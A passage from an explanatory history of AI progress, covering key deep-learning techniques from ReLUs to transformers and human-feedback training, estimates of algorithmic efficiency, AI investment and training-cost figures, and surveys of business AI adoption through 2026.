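The rectified linear unit replaces the S-shaped function with $f(x) = \max(0, x)$. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so active units pass corrections back without shrinking them. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) reported that deep networks built from these units reached their best results without pretraining when labelled examples were plentiful. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found that convolutional networks trained several times faster with rectified linear units than with tanh units, and said they could not otherwise have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet. Fukushima had used the same function in 1969, more than 40 years before these results.

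Together these results displaced layer-by-layer pretraining. AlexNet, the best-known system of 2012, started from random weights, six years after pretraining had made deep networks respectable. Dating the arrival of deep learning to the 2006 paper therefore ties it to a technique that AlexNet did not use.

Dropout reduced overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, so it had ample room to memorise. During training, dropout switches off each unit in the chosen layers with probability one half, independently for every example, so no unit can rely on any particular other unit being present. After training, all the units run with their outputs halved, which approximates averaging over a huge number of smaller networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*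 reports that the network overfitted substantially without dropout and needed about twice as many training steps with it. The method uses extra compute to make better use of limited data, which made sense when labelled images were scarcer than GPU time.

### Longer sentences and more layers, 2014 to 2017

By 2014 researchers could translate with a pair of recurrent networks. One compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other produced the translation from that list. Translation quality fell for long sentences because the list stayed the same size regardless of sentence length. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck with attention. Before producing each word, their system gave every position in the source sentence a weight and took a weighted average of what the first network had stored for those positions.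 This let the second network draw on different parts of the sentence for different words.

Image networks had reached 20 to 30 layers by early 2015, and going deeper was difficult. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization at that time. For each unit, it subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Keeping signals in a steady range allowed larger weight updates at each training step, and one image classifier matched its earlier accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps. Researchers have since challenged Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why the method works, though the speed-up was easy to reproduce.

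Very deep networks still had a stranger problem. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a network with 56 layers fitted even its own training images worse than one with 20. Overfitting can't explain that, because an overfitted network does well on its training data. The deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and left the remaining layers idle, but training didn't find that solution. In December 2015 they made it easy to find by adding each block's input to its output:

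$$y = x + F(x)$$

A block with nothing to contribute only has to make $F(x)$ zero. Corrections also pass directly back through the $x$ term. With these residual connections, the group trained ResNet, a 152-layer network that won that year's ImageNet contest. The LSTM had used the same additive method across time steps in the 1990s. In May 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber had applied it across deep layers, using gated connections, in what they called highway networks. Schmidhuber describes ResNet as a highway network whose gates are always open.

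Recurrent networks had a further weakness that had little to do with accuracy. They must finish one word before starting the next, which wastes a chip built to do thousands of things at once. In June 2017 a Google team led by Ashish Vaswani published the transformer, which dispenses with recurrence and relies on attention among the words of a text. Each token $i$ gets a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all lists of $d$ numbers that the network calculates from the token. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values,

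$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

so tokens whose keys match the query count for more. During training, all positions can go through this calculation at the same time. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length: 1,000 tokens need a million comparisons, and 2,000 need four million.

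Unlike backpropagation, the transformer did not have to wait for chips, because its designers built it for existing hardware. It combined attention from 2014 with residual connections from 2015. Schmidhuber dates a relative of the transformer, with a simplified form of attention, to his own work of March 1991. Even if the two are related, the 1991 version was not used at large scale, so its date is weak evidence of when architecture moved AI forward.

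### Raw text and human judgements, 2017 to 2022

The need for labelled examples still limited progress in language. A team building a program to detect the tone of reviews or answer questions had to collect thousands of them for that one task. In 2018 several groups first trained a single network on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it on a small labelled set for each task. OpenAI's GPT, released in June, learned by predicting the next token, while Google's BERT, released in October, learned by filling in hidden words. Both were transformers and beat systems designed for individual tasks.

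Pretraining on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning resembles the recipe of 2006, but the purpose had changed. Hinton and colleagues needed good starting values for a network that would otherwise train badly. By 2018 researchers could train a deep network from random values, and they pretrained it to capture the knowledge contained in the text. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had already pretrained LSTMs in this way in 2015, but the approach became dominant only with transformers and more compute, so there was again a delay between the idea and its main effect.

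A model trained only to continue text doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions, because such lists occur on the web. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had turned such comparisons into a training signal in 2017. They fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices:

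$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score the reward model assigns. The main network was then trained to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and published the result, InstructGPT, in early 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison measured how well the answers served the request rather than overall ability, and the smaller model knew less. Still, the result shows that users had been unable to reach much of GPT-3's ability. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed in November 2022, five years after the robot experiment.

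### Did ideas come steadily or in jumps?

A list of famous papers makes progress look like a series of jumps, partly because it omits the hundreds of small improvements in between. A jump could mean a single step up, after which progress continues at its old pace, or a lasting change of pace. Ho and colleagues looked for both in their data on language models. They estimate that the models' algorithmic efficiency doubled about every eight months on average.

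Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of efficiency gains changed by splitting the data at the start of a chosen year and fitting separate doubling times before and after. They repeated this for every year from 2016 to 2020. Efficiency appeared to grow faster after each split, but usually only slightly. The difference was very pronounced only for the 2017 split, and they conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

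The 2017 result is weak evidence that the transformer, which came out that year, caused a lasting acceleration. Such an acceleration should also show up fairly clearly when the split moves by a year, since most of the same models stay on the same side, and it doesn't. Models from before 2017 are sparse in the data, so the earlier doubling time is poorly known, and with five splits to choose from, one may stand out by chance. Ho and colleagues say that the test also lacks the statistical power to rule out smaller changes of pace. It does count against the view that good ideas became scarce after the transformer, because the estimated pace rises a little with a split at 2018.

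To estimate the gain from the transformer alone, Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. They assumed that being a transformer multiplies a model's reducible loss by a constant factor, on top of the steady improvement with time. They estimated that this factor lowers the loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%. Because extra compute lowers the loss very slowly, achieving the same reduction without the transformer would take an estimated 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times. The two central estimates imply that doubling compute lowers the loss by about 1.6%.

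Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer supplied about a fifth of all algorithmic gains in language modelling over nine years, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the total is held fixed, the ends of the interval correspond to shares of about 12% and 38%. The central estimate assumes a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the scale of frontier models when they wrote, but about 80% of the models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. The estimate is 6.6-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP, so this assumption matters less than the width of the interval.

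Hernandez and Brown's sixtyfold reduction in compute for translation seems inconsistent with these numbers because it measures more than the transformer's effect. It compares the transformer with a system from September 2014, so it includes every other improvement of the following 33 months, such as attention. At the average pace Ho and colleagues estimate, those improvements would reduce compute about 15-fold, leaving a roughly fourfold reduction from the transformer itself. This reconciliation is rough because the tasks differ and the average pace already includes some of the transformer's effect.

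The 7.2-fold figure may also be too low because Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, the amount of text a model can use when it makes a prediction. They note that tests with more than about 1,000 tokens of context might show a larger gain, since transformers may make better use of long contexts than recurrent networks do. They also warn that their model is better suited to measuring progress over several years than to measuring the value of one innovation.

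A smaller advance came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance gives a 1.75-fold gain at the scale of GPT-2, GPT-3's 2019 predecessor, and a fourfold gain at the scale of PaLM. The gain required no change in architecture and, like some others, grew with compute.

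Ho and colleagues measure only pretraining, so their estimates exclude human feedback and other improvements to finished models. Their smooth doubling time is partly a result of their method, which fits one steady rate to scattered data. The evidence is consistent with a steady accumulation of small gains and a few large steps, of which the transformer is the best measured, but it isn't enough to tell whether the underlying pace ever changed.

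### What the models of 2025 and 2026 kept

Backpropagation, attention, residual connections and pretraining followed by fine-tuning all remain in use. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a transformer, as do the published designs of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers of the leading closed models disclose few such details, so open-weight models provide better evidence that the other techniques remain in use.

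Several ideas survive in altered form. Language models still normalise their signals, but within each token instead of across a batch, because batch averages work poorly on text of varying length. Smoother, gated functions have mostly replaced the plain rectified unit. Models are still trained on human feedback, but now also on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Training on such tasks was the main new element of DeepSeek-R1.

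Pretraining mostly no longer uses dropout. Google trained PaLM without it in 2022, since a model that sees most of its training text only once has little chance to memorise that text. Convolutional networks and LSTMs are no longer central to language processing, although recurrence has partly returned. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, replaces three of every four attention layers with recurrent layers from the same family as Schmidhuber's 1991 networks.

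## Capital

Broad investment in AI companies and spending on training models rose and fell at different times. Broad investment, which is thousands of times larger, fell by about a third in 2022. In August of that year, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which cost about eight times as much to train as any earlier model in Epoch AI's list.

### Broad investment

The most widely quoted count of AI investment comes from the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It adds up mergers and acquisitions, minority-stake purchases, public offerings and private investment, which it defines as funding rounds for companies that have raised more than \$1.5 million. The table compares the totals in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* with the revised totals in the *AI Index Report 2026*.

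| Year | 2023 edition (\$ billion) | 2026 edition (\$ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2013 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 2015 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 2019 | 95.6 | 103.3 |
| 2020 | 146.7 | 221.9 |
| 2021 | 276.1 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 189.6 | 253.3 |

In the 2023 edition, investment grew every year through 2021, reaching 19 times its 2013 level, and then fell by 31% in 2022. Private investment on its own fell by 26.7% to \$91.9 billion, its first fall in the series. The number of funding rounds dropped by 12%, but rounds of more than \$1 billion rose from four to six.

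Many of the companies in the count have little to do with AI research. The largest private round of 2022, at \$2.54 billion, went to GAC Aion, a Chinese electric-car maker. Jahez, a Saudi food-delivery company, had one of the five largest public offerings. Anthropic, which trains large language models, raised \$0.58 billion in its largest round of 2022.

Some entries may be mistakes. Stanford HAI lists a \$1.5 billion round for Uali, an Argentine drone company, which would be nearly all of Argentina's \$1.52 billion for the year. The report's written summary of the three largest rounds omits both this round and a \$2.15 billion round in the same table for Idience, a South Korean drug company.

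The biggest deal of any kind in 2022 was Microsoft's purchase of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, for \$19.8 billion. This money, a tenth of the year's total, went to Nuance's shareholders, so it didn't directly pay for any research or computing. The five largest acquisitions, which include the antivirus company Avast and the home-security company Vivint, make up 30% of the total. Microsoft announced the Nuance purchase in April 2021 and completed it in March 2022. If Stanford HAI had dated it by the announcement, the total would have fallen 43% in 2022 instead of 31%.

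The omissions matter more for the history of AI. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that it leaves out companies' internal research, their capital expenditure and public funding. The series therefore omits Google's spending on its own AI researchers and TPUs, and Microsoft's spending on data centres. Our World in Data also says that the series excludes publicly traded companies, yet the 2022 data include Nuance, Citrix and Avast, which were publicly traded until they were acquired. The exclusion probably applies to what listed companies spend on themselves.

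Private investment figures leave out public money, which is substantial in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds put \$184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The 2023 edition of its AI Index counts \$95.1 billion of private investment in China from 2013 to 2022, about half as much.

The revised investment totals match the old ones up to 2018 and are higher afterwards. Quid, which supplies the data, keeps adding firms to its database. The revised total for 2020 is \$75 billion, or 51%, higher than the old one. Private investment and acquisitions account for only about \$26 billion of that increase, so the rest must come from minority stakes and public offerings.

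This revision changes the timing as well as the size of the boom. In the 2023 edition, investment grew fastest in 2021, by 88%. In the 2026 edition, the fastest growth up to 2022 was in 2020, at 115%, and growth slowed to 63% in 2021. The 2026 edition still shows a fall in 2022, of 30% in total investment and 22% in private investment.

### Other counts of the same money

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) keeps a separate series covering venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* found nearly \$40 billion of disclosed investment in privately held AI companies in 2019, across more than 3,100 deals. CSET estimated the true total could be twice as large, because many companies don't disclose what they raise. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 AI Index, private investment plus acquisitions, was \$87 billion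 for 2019, slightly above the top of CSET's range.

The higher CSET figure depends heavily on estimates. Undisclosed deals typically make up about 40% of the total, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). CSET gives them the median value of similar deals, according to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025). CSET identifies AI companies by keywords and industry tags, so a company can enter the series by describing itself differently. This would make investment appear to grow faster when AI is fashionable.

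CSET's regional figures also show a boom in China that is not visible in the global total. Disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell almost to its 2015 level by 2019. Investment in Western Europe, Israel, India, Japan and Singapore was growing quickly.

Commercial trackers disagree even more. For 2021, ABI Research's *Global 2021 AI Venture Capital Investment Nears 2019 Historical High* (2022) reports \$22.3 billion of venture investment. CB Insights counted \$69.7 billion, according to TechNewsLit (2023), and the AI Index reports \$125.4 billion of private investment. The series also don't move together, so differences in definition probably don't explain the gaps. ABI Research reports that investment fell by a third in 2020, while private investment in the AI Index rose by 12%. For 2019, VentureBeat's *AI startup funding hit new high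 of \$26.6 billion in 2019* reports a record from CB Insights but notes that PitchBook, another tracker, found fewer and smaller deals than in 2018.

The evidence for the fall in 2022 is stronger, since CB Insights also found a fall, which it put at 34%. TechNewsLit reports that funding for other technology start-ups fell too, so the drop probably reflects the supply of venture capital that year more than investors' view of AI.

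### Purchases and pledges

The laboratories behind the best-known systems got much of their money from a few deals, and the announcement dates are a poor guide to when they spent it. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had recently founded. Google didn't disclose the price, but the journalist Cade Metz later reported that it had won an auction with a bid of \$44 million. DNNresearch had no product, so Google was paying mainly for the three researchers and their methods.

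Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed sum. Prices reported in the press ranged from \$400 million to \$650 million. Google continued to fund the laboratory, and DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a Google group company waiving about £1.1 billion of its debt, more than the highest reported purchase price. The AI Index leaves out this kind of funding because it counts as internal spending.

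OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with \$1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers. The founders said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that Musk had given less than \$45 million and other donors more than \$90 million, so roughly an eighth of the pledged amount arrived as donations. Recording \$1 billion of AI funding in 2015 would therefore overstate the amount and date it too early.

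In July 2019 Microsoft announced a \$1 billion investment in OpenAI, which by then had a for-profit arm. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said it was a cash investment that OpenAI could draw on as needed and planned to spend in less than five years. The companies didn't announce a payment schedule. OpenAI also agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, so part of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. The commitment was far larger than OpenAI's immediate training costs. The final training run for GPT-3, which appeared ten months later, cost an estimated \$2 million.

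### What a training run costs

Estimates like this one come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They studied 41 models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Chips remain useful after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value its chips lost while it lasted. Chips lose value because newer ones offer more computing per dollar, an improvement they put at $10^{0.14} \approx 1.38$-fold a year. The hardware cost is then approximately

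$$\text{cost} = P \times 10^{-0.14a} \times \frac{h}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10,$$

where $P$ is the purchase price per chip, including its share of the servers and network, $a$ is the chip's age in years when training starts, and $h$ is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. There are 8,760 hours in a year.

Nvidia's A100 chip cost about \$15,000 in 2020, or about \$30,700 including its share of the server and network. A year later, this hardware would be worth about \$22,300, and each hour of training would reduce that value by about 82 cents. A run with 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours would therefore cost about \$820,000, plus electricity.

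By this method, the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. As a check, Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices for the same chips. The costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

The largest uncertainty in the cost estimates comes from Google's TPUs. Google has never sold these chips, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what each one cost to make and what a comparable GPU would have sold for, then chose a value in between, about \$5,000. Excluding models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year.

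Individual cost estimates are much less reliable than the trend. Cottier and colleagues think the true cost of a GPU-trained model could be three or four times higher or lower than their figure, and that of a TPU-trained model up to five times higher or lower. Meta's training log for its language model OPT-175B, one of the few outside checks, implies a cost of \$1.98 million, compared with estimates of \$1.5 million based on rental prices and \$700,000 based on lost chip value.

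The following examples come from Epoch AI's table, which uses the same method. The last column divides compute by cost.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GNMT, Google's translation system | September 2016 | $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ | \$200,000 | $3.3 \times 10^{16}$ |
| OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2 | December 2019 | $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ | \$4 million | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ |
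| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | \$2 million | $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia language model | October 2021 | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | \$4 million | $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | \$3 million | $8.3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | \$5 million | $5.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
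| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | \$40 million | $5.3 \times 10^{17}$ |

The cost of the most expensive training run rose only from \$4 million to \$5 million between December 2019 and November 2022, although the fitted trend implies about a 13-fold increase. Record training costs therefore paused while broad investment boomed, nearly tripling from 2019 to 2021 according to the 2023 AI Index. Errors in the individual estimates could explain some of that pause, and the table covers only models with enough public information. The jump in cost from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is more certain, because compute also rose eightfold. That jump came earlier than the publication dates suggest, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to Cottier and colleagues, in the middle of the slump in broad investment.

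The five 2022 models in Epoch AI's table cost about \$9 million in total to train. Broad investment that year was \$189.6 billion, about 20,000 times as much, so even a large change in spending on frontier training would not have shown up in the AI Index.

### Chips, staff and energy

A final training run is only part of the cost of a model. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments, failed attempts and researchers for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. For staff, they estimated how much time the contributors named in each paper spent on the model, then multiplied it by typical industry pay, with a median of \$330,000 a year including shares.

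In these estimates, computing hardware accounts for 47% to 64% of the total cost, research staff for 29% to 49% and energy for 2% to 6%. Excluding equity from pay reduces the staff share to between 19% and 33%. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of the whole project rose from \$4 million to \$90 million, and the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284. Staff remained a similar fraction of the total, so spending on staff grew roughly as fast as spending on hardware. The estimates exclude data-centre buildings, the staff who run them and the purchase of training data.

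Training-cost estimates spread the cost of the chips over their useful life, but someone has to pay for the chips before training starts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training hardware cost \$800 million to buy, 20 times the \$40 million charged to the final run. OpenAI trained the model on Microsoft's cloud, so it could rent this hardware without raising the full purchase price itself. The purchase price is the better guide to who could afford to train such a model and when the money was needed. It counts as capital expenditure, which the AI Index omits.

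### How much of the growth in compute came from money

Frontier training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018. If cost grew 2.4-fold, each dollar bought $4.2/2.4 = 1.75$ times as much compute every year. In logarithmic terms, money's share of the growth is then

$$\frac{\ln 2.4}{\ln 4.2} \approx 0.61$$

Higher spending therefore explains about 61% of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing the remaining 39%. Spending's share could be from 48% to 74% across the 90% interval for cost growth, before allowing for any error in the growth rate for compute.

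The calculation is weakened by using growth rates from two different samples. The 4.2-fold rate describes models from about 2018 onwards, while the 2.4-fold rate starts in 2016 and covers only models whose costs Cottier and colleagues could estimate. The result could be wrong if costs grew at a different rate after 2018, or if models with published details were unusually cheap.

Epoch AI's table avoids this problem because it gives both compute and cost for each model. Straight lines fitted to the logarithms of compute and cost for all 51 runs from 2016 to 2023 show compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and cost 2.4-fold. Higher spending then accounts for about 60% of the growth in compute on a log scale, so the mismatch makes little difference to the central estimate.

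The result is more sensitive to a few doubtful entries. The table lists AlphaGo Zero as costing \$600,000, three times as much as GNMT, but using a tenth of the compute. One likely reason is that the cost includes the chips that simulated its games, while the compute figure leaves them out. Without AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, money's share rises to about 68%.

The split between higher spending and cheaper computing also varies a great deal over shorter periods, which a single percentage for the whole period averages out. From OpenAI Five to GPT-3.5, compute rose 39-fold while cost rose by only a quarter, so nearly all the growth came from cheaper computing. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose 68-fold and cost 20-fold, so higher spending accounts for about 71% of the growth.

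Computing also became cheaper for reasons other than falling chip prices. The 1.38-fold yearly improvement that Cottier and colleagues used to depreciate hardware applies to 32-bit arithmetic and is well below 1.75-fold. The switch to shorter, faster number formats probably accounts for part of the gap. Researchers first had to learn to train networks reliably at lower precision, so part of the saving came from better methods.

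## Deployment and adoption

In 2012, the year of AlexNet, Google put a neural network into the speech recognition on Android phones. In 2023, US government statisticians found that only 3.7% of American businesses used AI, although tens of millions of people had been using ChatGPT for months. Deployment can therefore look early if it means new models inside a large company's products, late if it means use by ordinary firms, or sudden if it means direct use by the public.

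### Neural networks inside existing products

Older speech recognisers used a statistical method called a Gaussian mixture to match short slices of sound to parts of words. In December 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton reported that a deep network did this matching better on a standard test. Google launched its own version in Android's voice search in mid-2012. In a joint paper that year, Hinton and researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM reported that the network got 12.3% of words wrong on Google's voice recordings. The older method got 16.0% wrong, even though it was trained on much more speech.

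In September 2016, Google Translate began using the neural system GNMT for Chinese-to-English translation, which received about 18 million requests a day. On sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, human raters found about 60% fewer errors in GNMT's output than in the old system's. By November, GNMT handled translation between English and eight other languages.

Adoption in search ranking is harder to date because Google changes its ranking constantly and discloses little. In October 2015 the company revealed RankBrain, a learned component that helped interpret unfamiliar queries. In 2019 it announced that it was using BERT on about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

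| Product | Method it relied on | Launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Android voice search | Deep network for speech sounds, December 2009 | Mid-2012 | 2.5 years |
| Google Translate | Attention, September 2014 | September 2016 | 2 years |
| Google Search | BERT, October 2018 | October 2019 | 1 year |

These gaps are short because one company made every decision. Once Google had a better model that was cheap enough to run, it could switch millions of people to it without their having to buy or learn anything. The three launches are successes that Google chose to publicise, so the typical gap was probably longer.

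The cost of running the models was a serious constraint. Google engineers later described a 2013 projection that if people searched by voice for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the computing capacity of its data centres to run the speech networks. This led Google to design the first TPU, a chip that could run neural networks but not train them. In this case, expected deployment helped cause a hardware advance.

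### Why surveys of firms disagree

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys businesses worldwide about AI every year, and Stanford HAI reports that adoption in these surveys levelled off between 50% and 60% by 2022. American government surveys show much lower adoption. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which covered five technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) uses the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of executives.

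| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Weighting | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| McKinsey, 2022 | 1,492 respondents worldwide | AI adopted in at least one business function | Country's share of world GDP | 50% |
| Annual Business Survey, 2018 | 447,000 US firms | Any of five technologies used in production | Firms count equally | Under 6% |
| Annual Business Survey, 2018 | Same firms | Same | By employment | 18% |
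| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, September 2023 | US employers | Producing goods or services with AI in the past two weeks | Firms count equally | 3.7% |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, early October 2026 | US employers | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Firms count equally | 24.6% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | US executives | Any AI use by the firm | By employment | 78% |

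Bonney and colleagues find that, on a comparable basis, firms' use of AI was substantially higher in 2023 and 2024 than before 2019. The reported share fell from 6% in the 2018 survey to 3.7% in 2023 because McElheran and colleagues excluded firms that answered "do not know", while Bonney and colleagues counted them, which lowers the share that said yes.

Weighting makes a large difference because most firms are small and most people work for large ones. According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56%. The large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages the Census results up to early October 2026 by size of firm: 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249,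 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and about 23% for smaller ones. Counting every firm equally gives

$$0.95 \times 23 + 0.026 \times 27.9 + 0.015 \times 33.5 + 0.009 \times 40.7 \approx 23\%.$$

Weighting the same answers by employment gives

$$0.266 \times 23 + 0.076 \times 27.9 + 0.097 \times 33.5 + 0.562 \times 40.7 \approx 34\%.$$

The surveys also define AI use differently. McElheran and colleagues counted only AI used in production, not in invention, according to MIT Sloan. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a factory that wrote its job advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. Bonney and colleagues add that firms may leave out minor uses, or may not know that a supplier's software contains AI. For these reasons, a shop that translated customers' emails with GNMT in 2017 might well not have counted itself as an AI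 user.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Allen's growth figures imply a usage rate of about 9.6% in September 2025, and the first survey with the new wording found 17.3%. Reported use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. The larger proportional rise in manufacturing makes sense, since much of a manufacturer's AI use is likely to be in its offices.

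The Census Bureau's new wording improved its coverage of business AI adoption but made the new figures impossible to compare with earlier ones. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* mentions a Census economist who opposed the change because the Bureau could no longer track growth from 2023. Ramp, a payments company with its own adoption index, supports the change, arguing that back-office work matters too.

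McKinsey's respondents differ from the average firm in ways that weighting by GDP can't correct. They chose to answer a survey about AI, and many work for very large organisations. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) reports that 36% of respondents to the 2026 survey worked for organisations with revenue above \$1 billion, and nearly nine in ten reported regular AI use. Surveys of small firms can also produce very high figures if the sample is unusual. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Their adoption rate was almost four times the Census figure for small firms, although the questions weren't identical.

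Weighting by employment at least tripled the rate in the 2018 survey. In the winter of 2025 to 2026 it raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8; *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% weighted by employment. The change of wording also raised the measured rate by a factor of about 1.8. Applying both adjustments to the 3.7% of September 2023 gives roughly 12% to 20%. McKinsey's 50% for the previous year is still 2.5 to 4 times higher, so much of the gap must come from who replied, which countries they work in and how recent the use had to be.

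The survey of executives supports this. Its 78% is 2.4 times the Census figure of 32%, even though both describe American firms in nearly the same months and weight by employment. Wording and the choice of respondent probably matter more than Allen suggests. Allen attributes the gap between the 78% and the unweighted Census figure of 18% mainly to differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis, but weighting by employment closes only 14 of those 60 percentage points. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use, as Allen notes, and 10% to 11% of those who completed the Census survey in late 2025 didn't know whether their firm used it.

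The trend in McKinsey's adoption figures is at least as hard to interpret as their level. Stanford HAI says adoption more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, but most of the rise came in a single year, from 20% in 2017 to 47% in 2018, when McKinsey also loosened its definition. In 2017 a firm had to use AI at scale or in a core part of its business, while in 2018 it needed only one AI capability embedded in a product or process. Both the early boom and the later plateau are therefore weak evidence of when firms adopted AI.

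Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of Census data, shows reported AI use rising steadily under the same question wording, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Census Bureau then changed the question again to comply with an executive order, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and a note giving the former name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" answers slipped to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the change. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose slightly, from 27% to 28%, and in the following survey the overall figure was 25.0%.

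Payment records from Ramp show that more than half of its customers paid for AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports this as a share of all businesses, which is too broad. The records also cover late 2022 and show adoption jumping after ChatGPT's launch. The fortnightly Census questions on AI began in September 2023, too late to show whether firms changed course when ChatGPT launched.

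### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened a programming interface to selected testers in June. A developer's program sent in text and received a continuation, and OpenAI soon began charging by the token. The company had little experience of making products. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?*, the manager who led engineering in OpenAI's Applied group, which turns research into products, says the group was brand new in October 2020. OpenAI kept a waiting list for the interface until November 2021. People could also type into a web page called the Playground, but OpenAI had designed it for developers, with settings such as randomness and length.

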